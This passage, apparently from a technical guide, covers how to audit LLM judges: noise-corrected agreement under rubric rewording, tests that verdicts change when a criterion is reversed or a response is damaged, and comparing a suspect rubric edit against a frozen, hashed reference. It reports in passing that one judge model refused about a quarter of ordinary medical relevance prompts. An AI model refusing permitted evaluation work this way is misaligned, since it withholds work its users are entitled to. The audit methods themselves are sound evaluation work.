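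For example, suppose a judge passes a response with probability 0.9 under wording A and 0.6 under wording B. Verdicts from the two wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Two runs of A agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and two runs of B with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the repeat baseline is their average, 0.67. The difference is 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09, which matches −½(0.3² + 0.3²). The raw disagreement between wordings is 42%, but 33 of those percentage points come from the judge's own noise.

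The design repeats both prompts because the result can depend on which one is rerun. In this example, rerunning only A would give a difference of 0.58 − 0.82 = −0.24. Rerunning only B would give 0.58 − 0.52 = +0.06, as though the judge agreed with itself more when the prompt changed than when it stayed the same.

Weng and colleagues rerun only the original policy, which may explain why some of their noise-adjusted flip rates fall below zero. On R-Judge, one of their two main benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini flipped 2.9 percentage points less often under rewording than on repeats, and the 95% interval (−5.0 to −0.7) makes chance an unlikely explanation. They attribute the result to higher noise on that benchmark's short, formulaic records, but noise that affects reworded and repeated runs equally should cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other.

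Another possible cause is the reference verdict, which Weng and colleagues set for each item as the majority of the three reruns. If they count flips against that majority, a rewrite that has no effect will appear to reduce flips, because a majority of three is steadier than a single run. For example, a judge that passes an item 90% of the time under both wordings would differ from its own majority on 12.2% of new calls, but two single runs would differ 18% of the time. The apparent effect would be −5.8 points when the true effect is zero. The paper doesn't include this calculation, and its proof that the estimate is unbiased treats both terms as comparisons between single runs.

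The missing repeats also limit what one can conclude from individual items. In one of the paper's cases, an agent finds a public-health article and republishes it on a blog. DeepSeek-V3.2 called this safe in all three runs of the original policy, and safe again when the rewrite put the policy in the passive voice. It called the same record unsafe, citing copyright, when the rewrite replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from". Without a second run under that wording, we cannot tell whether the new verdict was stable or one that the judge returns only occasionally, even though the change looks like an effect of wording.

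### Reading the size of the difference

With only two possible verdicts, the formula simplifies to −(*p* − *q*)², which is minus the squared change in the probability of a pass. A difference of −0.057 could mean that 5.7% of items switch completely between pass and fail while the rest don't change, or that the pass probability moves by about 24 percentage points on every item, since 0.24² is about 0.057.

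Squaring makes small, widespread shifts hard to see. If a rewording raises the chance that the shorter response wins from 50% to 60% on every item, the difference is only −0.01. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything smaller than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, so this shift would count as negligible.

The signed shift reveals tampering. It averages zero between two runs of an identical prompt, because chance moves verdicts equally often in each direction, so the auditor has nothing to subtract. An auditor looking for tampering should report the signed shift beside the difference and use the repeats to judge how much the shift varies by chance.

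### What rewording cost 25 judges

The rebuilt JudgeSense has 880 items across four tasks. Judges decide whether a statement is factually correct, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 25 judges from eight developers, all but one at temperature zero. The set leans towards small and mid-sized models and includes none from OpenAI.

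The table gives the drop in agreement, as a positive number, averaged over the judges whose repeat baseline was at least 0.90.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges | Average loss | Larger than 0.02 after clustering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

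Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. That alone is a weak finding, because the measure's expected value is negative whenever two prompts produce even slightly different probabilities. With enough data, a test against zero would find a significant loss for any pair of wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point and base their claims on whether the loss exceeds 0.02.

The last column depends on how Bellibatlu and colleagues count the judges. Seven of the 25 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so a single sensitivity common to the Qwen models could look like seven pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore cluster the judges by developer when they estimate the uncertainty, which increases the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. All four tasks would have met the threshold without clustering, but preference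 and relevance miss it with clustering. Preference misses it narrowly, and only after a correction for testing four tasks at once.

Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have qualified.

Model size did not reliably predict stability. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 on factuality, and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 on relevance. Judges differed most on coherence, where losses ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. When scores on a scale are needed, the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of task.

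### Five answers or two

Coherence may look bad partly because its five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. A judge that hesitates between 3 and 4 can flip on a slight change in wording, while the same hesitation might never show up in a yes-or-no answer. To test this, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 and 5) and low (1 to 3) and recalculated the results from the same verdicts. The average loss fell 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. Coherence still lost more than any other task, but only about 1.3 times as much as factuality, compared with three times on the original scale.

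Most disagreements on the original scale were small. The typical judge gave the same rating under both wordings on 76% of items, and its chance-corrected agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.82. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 85% and 0.94.

Splitting at a point other than 4 would remove a different share of the loss. Someone who uses the five-point ratings directly, for instance as a training reward, should expect the larger figure. The smaller figure is fairer for comparing tasks.

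Binary answers can also hide instability. If a rewording lowers a judge's confidence in "yes" from near certainty to just over 50%, the judge still answers "yes" at temperature zero. The low loss on relevance may mean that judges are stable when they choose between passages, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to show their instability. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

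### When noise makes a judge look steady

Two judges in JudgeSense had similar raw agreement on coherence but very different results after correcting for their own noise, which means subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement across repeats. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating under both wordings on 66.8% of items and always matched its own repeats, for a corrected loss of 0.332. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed across wordings on 61.6% of items but matched its own repeats on only 67.0%, for a corrected loss of 0.054. The corrected figures alone make DeepSeek look like the steadier judge, though its ratings changed more often.

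The correction works here, since most of DeepSeek's changes would have happened without the rewording. But this doesn't show that DeepSeek is insensitive to wording, because noise flattens the answer probabilities under both prompts and so shrinks the difference between them. Averaging several DeepSeek calls might reveal a wording effect that single calls hide. Averaging wouldn't change Llama's result, because Llama would return the same rating every time for the same prompt.

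A simple model, not taken from the paper, gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge would be perfectly consistent without noise, but noise sometimes replaces its verdict with a coin toss, equally often on every item. If the repeat baseline is *R*, the measured loss is 2*R* − 1 times the loss without noise. With a baseline of 0.90, the measured loss is 80% of the loss without noise, and with a baseline of 0.75, it is half.

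Real noise can hide more of the wording effect than the coin-toss model predicts. In a pilot run that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrongly configured setting lowered the repeat baseline to 0.864 and the whole effect disappeared, whereas under the coin-toss model 73% of it would have remained. Noise probably affects close calls most, and these are also the items that a rewording is most likely to flip.

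After the pilot, they decided to report results with a repeat baseline below 0.90 but draw no conclusions from them. This rule applied to 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that had a result, and six of those 11 were on coherence.

This rule favors results with a larger apparent loss, because it selects for a high repeat baseline and the auditor subtracts that same baseline when measuring the loss. Some of those baselines will be high by luck. Bellibatlu and colleagues raise this objection and report the averages with and without the bar. Without it, the coherence loss falls from 0.181 to 0.158 and the preference loss from 0.045 to 0.042, while relevance rises from 0.034 to 0.039 and factuality stays at 0.057. The bar therefore inflates the headline result, though not by enough to change the conclusions. An auditor who can make more calls could avoid favoring baselines that are high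 by luck by applying the bar to one set of repeats and subtracting another.

The same judge can meet or miss the bar depending on how people run it. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls to its provider and inside an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent and controls its settings. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and didn't let the user set the temperature.

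| Task | Repeat baseline, direct | Repeat baseline, harness | Loss, direct | Loss, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.044 | 0.010 |
| Coherence | 0.998 | 0.684 | 0.206 | 0.124 |
| Relevance | 0.990 | 0.829 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Preference | 0.965 | 0.881 | 0.081 | 0.012 |

Haiku's agreement across wordings fell on every task, from 0.792 to 0.560 on coherence. The loss still shrank by 40% to 86%, because the baseline fell further. Bellibatlu and colleagues ruled out missing answers, parsing failures and accidental differences between the repeated prompts.

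On factuality, the baseline dropped only slightly, to 0.910, and the loss was 0.010, where the coin-toss model would predict about 0.036. With 250 items, some of that gap could be chance, and putting fifty items in one batch may change more than the judge's noise. The comparison covers only one judge and one harness, but it is still a good reason to audit a judge in the setup where it will run and to report the repeat baseline next to the difference.

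### Steady on repeats, unsteady under edits

A judge with low noise can still be sensitive to edits. Hassell and colleagues audited Gemma 3 4B on Search Arena, a set of paired answers to questions that require a web search. When they reran identical items, only 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts flipped, the lowest rate of the three judges they tested. Under edits that should not affect the verdict, 13.8% to 16.0% flipped. GPT-5.6 Luna flipped 5.2% to 5.3% of its verdicts on repeats and 10.5% under the same edits. A team that tested only repeatability would have picked Gemma, the judge most sensitive to these edits.

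Wording may not cause all of Gemma's flips, because the workbench's invariant edits also alter questions and responses and swap the order of paired candidates. A judge that always chose the first response would never flip on a repeat but would flip on every swap. Gemma picked the better answer on only 53.3% of items, so a position bias like this is plausible. The published totals don't separate the types of edit, but an auditor can check for the bias by reporting flips from swaps and paraphrases separately.

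Hassell and colleagues report the repeat and edit rates side by side without subtracting one from the other. This makes cases like Gemma's easy to spot, but readers have to do the correction themselves. The correction matters more for a judge such as Luna, whose repeats account for half of its flips.

### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have overstated how sensitive language models are to prompts. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 differently worded templates. They scored the answers once with the usual mechanical methods, such as matching the answer's exact form or comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and again with an LLM judge that decided whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

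On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under mechanical scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the mechanical scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, results were about equally stable under both methods. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scorers that reject correct answers in an unexpected form.

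This objection is serious for studies of models that answer questions, but it bears less directly on judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models under test and kept the judge's instructions fixed, apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. Even if a judge absorbs that variation, its own sensitivity to wording still needs measuring. Hua's judges also compared answers with a correct one, which is easier than rating coherence.

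In the human check in *Flaw or Artifact?*, annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual results change, if the changes cancel out, as with Rewording A in the ten-item example. Some of the changes may be noise or annotator error, since Hua and colleagues did not subtract a repeat baseline.

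The rest of the reply from Bellibatlu and colleagues is weaker. Hua and colleagues criticise rigid scoring, but Bellibatlu and colleagues respond as if the criticism were of leniency, saying their strict parsing and small answer sets keep leniency from inflating the estimate. Strict parsing is itself rigid, and JudgeSense counts any output its parser can't read as a disagreement, so a rewording that changes only the output's format can look like a change of verdict.

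For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance, the parser rejected 32.7% of replies under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and the apparent loss of 0.158 mostly reflects that gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues say this result is not evidence about wording, and the model's repeat baseline of 0.789 was below the threshold anyway. Weng and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini-3-Flash, which often returned malformed output. Its excess flip rate is 7.6% if they drop the unreadable replies and 26.6% if they count them as flips.

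The data in JudgeSense are stronger evidence against the objection than the argument about parsing is. On coherence, no judge had more than 0.8% unreadable replies, so parsing can't explain an average loss of 0.181. On factuality, most judges had no unreadable replies. They were more common on relevance, where they reached 9.2% for Gemma 4 31B and the evidence for a real effect was already weakest.

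Refusals need separate treatment from unreadable replies. Sonnet declined 24.7% of the calls on relevance, whose items come from medical literature, while Haiku declined none of the same prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues drop a pair if the judge refused either prompt, because a refusal isn't a verdict. The drawback is that a rewording can itself change whether the judge answers. They calculate that Sonnet's agreement across wordings could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on what the refused calls would have returned.

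## Testing that verdicts move when the meaning changes

The tests described so far count a changed verdict as a fault, so a judge that ignores its rubric passes all of them. Weng and colleagues point out that a safety judge that never uses its policy gives the same verdicts under every rewrite of it. An auditor therefore also needs to test variants that change the rubric's meaning and check that the verdicts change to match.

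### A judge that only measures length

Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two responses, whatever its instructions. Paraphrasing the router rubric, reordering its criteria or giving the judge a new role changes none of its verdicts. Its repeat baseline is 1.00 and its loss from rewording is zero. Swapping the candidates doesn't reveal this either, because the judge picks the longer response in either position and answers A about half the time. But it would still pick the longer response if the rubric's owner replaced the whole text with "prefer the shorter response".

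A comparison with human labels might not expose a judge that relies on surface form. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested predictors that used only the surface form of the responses on five public sets of labels. They matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of length by keeping winning responses no longer than losing ones. The shorter response then won 59.7% of the time, so a judge that preferred shorter responses would have looked competent.

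### Changing one criterion

The auditor can catch such a judge by keeping the response fixed, changing what the rubric asks for, and counting how many verdicts change to match. Suppose a pass-or-fail version of the router rubric has one criterion, "Pass the reply if it warns that the reset wipes the Wi-Fi password." The reversed criterion is "Pass the reply if it does not warn that the reset wipes the Wi-Fi password." Every reply either contains the warning or doesn't, so a correct judge changes its verdict on every item, while one that passes any reply over fifty words changes none.

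Removing a criterion gives a weaker prediction. Suppose the rubric requires working steps and a warning, and the auditor deletes the warning requirement. Replies that failed only because they lacked a warning should now pass, and no reply should go from pass to fail. To know how many verdicts should change, the auditor needs a separate mark for each criterion on at least a sample of the replies.

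Deleting a criterion can also change how the judge marks the remaining ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's decision on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it assesses alongside it, even when the response stays the same. The separate marks also help auditors detect this, because a changed mark on an unchanged criterion can't be a correct response to the deletion.

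Weng and colleagues tested all five judges by switching from a strict to a lenient safety policy. The share of verdicts that flipped was 32.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.0% for Gemini-3-Flash, 59.0% for GPT-5.6-sol, 61.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 70.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, which could not have happened if the judges had ignored the policy.

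Weng and colleagues score this test only by direction, though, so a judge that changed just one verdict in 200 would get a perfect score if that change went the right way. The benchmark's human labels allow a stricter comparison, because people labelled each agent record under both a strict and a lenient standard. Half of the paper's main sample came from records where the two labels differ. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, and the human standards matched the two policies, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141 and Haiku 64. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and either assumption could be wrong.

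Smaller changes of meaning had much less effect. When Weng and colleagues softened "must not" to "should avoid", the flip rate minus the rate on repeat runs ranged from −2.5% to 6.1% across the five judges, about the same as for rewrites that preserved the meaning. They conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with "comparable strength". That matches the result for the softened verb, but switching to a lenient policy moved at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that preserved the meaning.

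### Reading the two results together

Chen and colleagues define two numbers for a judge. Stability is the probability that its verdict stays the same after a meaning-preserving edit, and responsiveness is the probability that its verdict changes after a meaning-changing one. They prove that neither limits the other. A judge that always returns the same verdict has stability 1 and responsiveness 0, while a judge that flips at any edit has stability 0 and responsiveness 1. The two numbers average 0.5 for both judges, so a single combined score does not distinguish them. The paper's experiments edit the judged text, not the rubric, but the argument applies to both.

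| | Verdicts follow the change in meaning | Verdicts do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable under rewording** | The judge applies the rubric. Keep it and store the prompt for later comparisons. | The judge probably ignores the criterion. Check the variants by hand, then try another model or have the judge assess that criterion alone. |
| **Unstable under rewording** | The judge may apply the rubric unsteadily, or may flip at any edit. Check the direction of the flips before trusting it, and reduce the instability first. | The verdicts depend little on the rubric. Replace the judge. |

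The bottom-left cell is the easiest to misread. A judge that picks pass or fail at random changes its verdict on half of all reversed criteria, which looks like partial understanding. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum stability in advance and do not interpret responsiveness for any judge below it. They also ask each judge for a graded score and apply the pass/fail cut-off themselves, because a judge with a cautious cut-off changes its verdict less often after every kind of edit.

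The seven judges, compared at a stability of at least 0.90, averaged 0.945 on stability and 0.319 on responsiveness, which puts them nearer the top-right cell than the top-left. Their task was to decide whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They flipped on 44.5% of edits that extended a claim to a new domain, but on only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Removing a hedge, like softening the verb in the safety policy, changes how firmly a text commits but not what it covers. The experiments are too different to establish a common cause, but they give an auditor reason to include words of degree among the meaning-changing variants.

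### Reversed criteria on HealthBench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result on reversed criteria. It first tests whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the rubric's text alone, without the response. On HealthBench, where clinicians wrote the criteria for each medical conversation, a classifier that read only the criterion predicted the verdict with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This need not be the judge's fault. If weak models usually omit exact doses, a perfect judge would usually fail them on criteria that require exact doses, and the classifier could learn that pattern.

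To rule out such differences in difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from Gemma and LLaMA models. They had Mistral-7B reverse a criterion for each and checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed the same response under both versions. Its verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma responses and 32.2% for LLaMA. The counts, which add up to 999 for LLaMA, are more informative than the percentages.

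| Verdicts under the original and reversed criterion | Gemma responses | LLaMA responses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, as expected | 168 | 322 |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 | 31 |
| "Violated" both times | 824 | 646 |

Nearly all the failures are in the last row, where a correct judge might also have kept its verdict. Suppose the criterion is "recommends a starting dose of 12.5 mg" and the reversed version is "recommends a starting dose above 12.5 mg". A response that mentions no dose fails both. The verdict has to change only if the reversed version is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend a starting dose of 12.5 mg". A manual check that each criterion had been reversed could easily approve both kinds of reversal.

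The published counts don't show how many of the reversals were strict negations. If all were, the judge was wrong on 83.2% and 67.8% of pairs. If none were, the only certain errors are the pairs where it found both versions satisfied, which are 0.8% and 3.1%. The judge may answer "violated" by default, which would be a serious fault, but the data don't distinguish that from many badly reversed criteria.

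An edit meant to reverse a criterion may fail to do so. Chen and colleagues had three people check 288 model-written edits that were meant to make a claim stronger or broader and that another model had already approved. By majority vote, 42 of the edits failed, and for one type of edit only 58% worked. An auditor can avoid many of these failures by writing the negation by rule, for example by putting "The response does not meet this criterion:" before the original text, which a program can check. Some judges may then have trouble with the negation. An auditor could avoid both problems by having people grade a sample under both versions and counting only the items where their verdicts reverse.

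Bagaria and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on reversing the rubric. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. Of 493 valid pairs, the judge passed only the response meant to satisfy the criterion in 37.7%, passed only the one meant to violate it in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in 44.4% (the paper's text gives this last figure as 39.6%, which doesn't match its counts). Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 25% and 50%. The same counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it.

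That is a poor result, though some of the responses, written by Mistral-7B, another small model, may have missed their target. The judge ran at temperature 1.0 and the study has no baseline of repeated runs, so noise accounts for an unknown share of the errors. Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one small judge from 2024, and the more recent judges in the safety study all followed a change of policy. The 16.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how another judge will perform, but it is a good reason to run the test on one's own.

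### Damaging the response instead

Hassell and colleagues test responsiveness by making the item worse. Six of their seven built-in directional edits damage the response, such as by cutting off its ending, inserting an unsupported claim or replacing it with a needless refusal. The seventh adds a requirement to the user's question that the response doesn't meet. The table gives the share of damaged items on which the judge's verdict got worse, on MT-Bench and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with pass-or-fail verdicts. The column headings name the model that wrote the edits.

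| Judge | MT-Bench, Qwen 3.8 Max | MT-Bench, Kimi K3 | GSM8K, Qwen 3.8 Max | GSM8K, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Gemma 3 4B's results illustrate why both kinds of test are needed. On MT-Bench, its verdicts flipped least often under harmless edits (2.4% to 2.8%), but it also detected the least damage. On GSM8K, it agreed with the correct labels about 90% of the time but missed nine in ten damaged solutions. A judge that passes almost everything would get both GSM8K figures if about nine in ten of the original solutions were correct.

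The detection rate also depends on which model inserted the errors. The average gap between the two writing models is 7.5 points, but some gaps are larger, such as 19 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K. Harmless edits probably depend less on the writer because they all have to keep the same meaning, while an inserted error can be subtle or glaring. Detection rates can therefore be compared between judges only on the same damaged items.

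In the workbench's published MT-Bench walkthrough, any fall in the score counts as detecting the damage, while harmless edits get a one-point allowance. A judge whose scores vary slightly between runs will therefore be credited with detecting some damage by chance. Rerunning the undamaged items and counting how often their scores fall would show how often this happens.

The length-measuring judge would do well on some of these edits. It would mark down a response that was cut off or replaced with a short refusal, because the edit makes it shorter, but it would prefer a response with a false claim added. Auditors should therefore report detection separately for each type of damage. In the walkthrough, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught none of the format violations but did much better on unmet requirements. Even a judge that does well on every type may be recognising poor work from its general training,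 without using the rubric.

The *Judge Reliability Harness*, released in February 2026 by the US research institute RAND, includes a similar test that rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the rubric. The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of security and public safety risks, they gave the expected verdict on an average of 50.0% of rewritten responses (range 30% to 70%). On HarmBench, the average was 63.3% (range 53% to 80%).

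The samples are too small to rank the judges. FORTRESS had ten items, and the exact 95% confidence interval for five successes out of ten is 19% to 81%. The paper also gives ten items for HarmBench, but the scores are multiples of 1/15, which suggests fifteen. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, but when Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o-mini checked its own rewrites. Such errors are most likely on harmful content. The reviewers accepted these rewrites without editing any.

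The harness also altered 16 records of software agents from the AgentHarm benchmark so that they broke the rubric, and people edited 14 of them. Three judges each caught 87.5% of the violations, while Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, caught 68.75%, a difference of three records. The hand-editing may partly explain the higher rates, but the task differs too, so *Judge Reliability Harness* can't isolate the effect of the editing.

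An easier check uses responses whose correct scores are clear. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave six judges an empty answer sheet, which scored zero in all 432 gradings, and a reference sheet, which averaged 99.0% of full marks. A judge that gives everything the same score would fail this check, but one that rewards length would pass, because the empty sheet is also the shortest. Adding a long, worthless answer would improve the check.

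### Judges that choose between two responses

Damage tests are harder to interpret when the judge compares two responses. If the long router answer is much better than the short one, it may still deserve to win after someone inserts an error. Damaging the losing response should not change the verdict. Hassell and colleagues leave directional tests out of their pairwise audits because predicting a reversal would require knowing how the damaged response compares with the other one.

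The auditor can still test two weaker predictions. First, damaging a response should never turn it from loser into winner, so any flip in that direction is an error. Second, a response should beat a damaged copy of itself. A judge that picks the longer response would choose correctly when the copy is truncated and wrongly when the copy has an added false claim.

Reversing the rubric is simpler. If a single criterion decides every comparison, changing "prefer the more useful response" to "prefer the less useful response" should reverse every verdict except near-ties. But the router rubric has two criteria, and reversing the tie-break should affect only pairs in which both responses solve the problem. The auditor has to identify those pairs before counting.

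### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Many judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measure how well the criterion scores explain the overall one. They fit

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

to the judge's scores and report the share of variation in the overall score that the fit leaves unexplained. They also fit a version with squared terms and products of criteria, and keep whichever fits better. On Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, the unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 70.8%, and 87% to 90% with its reasoning turned off.

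An auditor can compute this measure from existing scores, without any rubric variants. It covers all the criteria at once, while a reversal tests one at a time. A criterion with a coefficient close to zero is a good candidate for the next reversal.

The unexplained share probably overstates how far judges depart from the rubric. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject of the question. A judge that did so would weight the criteria differently for coding and for poetry, so a single set of weights for all questions would fit its verdicts badly. The software also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract an answer, which weakens the fit further. The study covers one benchmark, and newer models have since replaced the judges it tested.

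A good fit isn't reassuring by itself either, because a judge that based its verdict on length and then gave every criterion a matching score would also fit almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which is what one would expect from a judge that forms a single impression and uses it to score all five. Strong responses may do well on most criteria, but correctness and conciseness would not normally be so closely correlated.

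Results are more encouraging for checklist judges, which answer a list of specific checks. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Haiku, Sonnet and Opus judges agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of 4,806 checks. A bad revision of the rubric spoiled the results in the same way under all three, so the verdicts did follow the text. If a program combines the answers by a fixed rule, those answers determine the overall verdict. The judge could still ignore the wording of a particular check, which the auditor can test by reversing its meaning.

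## Comparing a suspect rubric with a frozen reference

Suppose the owner of the support assistant finds the clause about users wanting "to get straight to the fix" in the router rubric, and nobody remembers adding it. The tests described so far measure how the judge reacts to rewording in general. To find out what this edit did, the owner needs a copy of the judge prompt from before the edit. The audit runs this copy, called the reference prompt, alongside the suspect one.

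### Storing the reference

Besides the items, the owner should store everything that can change a verdict: the full judge prompt, the model version, the decoding settings such as temperature and maximum reply length, and the parser that reads the judge's replies. The raw replies are worth keeping too.

It is easy to forget that the parser can also affect the results. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of models debate which of two responses was better. In one pairing, the final verdicts were 31.7 percentage points more accurate than the first-round verdicts. But the software counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for response A, and it didn't save the raw replies or record which ones it had failed to read. Some of the gain may therefore come from replies that only became readable in later rounds, and Yang and colleagues don't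 credit the gain to the debate.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it makes later edits to the stored text easy to detect because changing even one character gives a different string. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running judge evaluations, records separate hashes for the judge's system prompt and user template, along with the run's settings and code version. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a system that has a language model expand the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of borderline scores and rules about evidence, then hashes the whole bundle and reuses it unchanged for every item. Teams that publish results can also follow *LLJ Cards* (2026), a template for users of LLM judges to disclose their final prompts and the model they chose.

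The hash of the frozen rubric should be stored where the people who edit the rubric can't change it, or one of them could replace the text and the hash together. A changed hash shows only that the text is different, and even an extra space will change it. The auditor has to run the judge to learn whether the edit changes the verdicts.

### Counting verdicts by direction

The auditor runs the reference and the suspect prompt on the same items in the same session, then runs the reference again to measure the judge's noise. In an invented example, the items are 1,000 support questions, each with a short and a long response.

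| | Suspect: short wins | Suspect: long wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference: short wins** | 385 | 35 |
| **Reference: long wins** | 112 | 468 |

The two prompts give different verdicts on 147 items (the discordant pairs). Of these, 112 moved to the short response and 35 to the long one, so the flip rate is 14.7% and the signed shift towards short responses is +7.7 points.

McNemar's test is the usual test for such a table, and it uses only the discordant pairs. If the edit had no directional effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the test gives the probability that 147 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 112 to 35. That probability is less than one in a million. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* reports a smaller real case, in which 12 correct reports that used to pass failed after Claude Sonnet revised a hand-written checklist, and none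 changed the other way. The probability of 12 tosses all landing on the same side is 2 × 0.5¹², or 0.0005. With only four tosses it would be 0.125, which is weak evidence.

The direction of the flips matters most when the judge samples its answers. Suppose the suspect rubric raises the probability of a pass from 50% to 55% on every item. Agreement corrected for the judge's noise falls by the square of that change, as derived earlier. The loss is 0.05² = 0.0025, an eighth of the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important. But the pass rate rises by five percentage points, which adds 2,500 passes to a set of 50,000 training labels.

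The raw flip rate doesn't reveal the change either. On 1,000 items, the auditor should expect about 500 flips between the reference and the suspect rubric, and about the same number between two runs of the reference. With the suspect rubric, about 275 verdicts would move from fail to pass and 225 from pass to fail, while the two reference runs would split 250 to 250. At temperature zero, the judge would flip only on items where the edit changed its most probable answer, and each flip would lower agreement by one full item.

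### The benign band

McNemar's test can rule out the judge's noise as the cause of a shift, but not ordinary rewording. To rule that out, the auditor needs the benign band, the range of signed shifts that harmless rewordings of the reference produce on the same items. Suppose the auditor writes and checks twelve meaning-preserving variants of the router rubric, runs each one, and finds signed shifts between −1.9 and +3.1 points. The suspect rubric's shift of +7.7 points is well outside that range. Twelve is only illustrative, since the range tends to widen as the auditor adds variants.

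The harmless variant at +3.1 points might have 78 discordant pairs where the verdict moved to the short response and 47 where it moved to the long one. McNemar's test gives p < 0.01 for that split, so an auditor who relied on the test alone would have flagged a faithful paraphrase.

A shift outside the band is good evidence that the edit moves verdicts more than harmless rewording does, and the owner has reason to restore the reference while someone looks into it. The shift isn't evidence of tampering by itself, because verdicts don't show what the editor intended, and a band built from a dozen variants won't cover every harmless rewording. The edit may also be a deliberate policy change that nobody documented. To tell these cases apart, the owner has to check the edit against the stated criteria, find out who made it, and ask them why.

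Nor does a shift inside the band clear the editor, who may have picked the most favorable of many honest paraphrases.

### Giving pairwise verdicts a direction

An auditor can add up passes across items because a pass means the same thing on each one. Totalling wins for "Response A" isn't useful, because which response comes first is arbitrary. If the auditor shuffles the order, a shift towards A measures only position bias. To compute a useful signed shift, the auditor has to distinguish the two responses in each pair by a property that means the same thing on every item.

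Trusted human labels are one way to tell whether the suspect rubric makes the judge more or less accurate. If people have marked the better response in each pair, the auditor counts the verdicts that moved from wrong to right, subtracts those that moved from right to wrong, and divides by the number of items to get the change in accuracy. The reference judge's own verdicts can't replace the human labels, because every flip would then count as an error and the change in accuracy would equal the negative of the flip rate.

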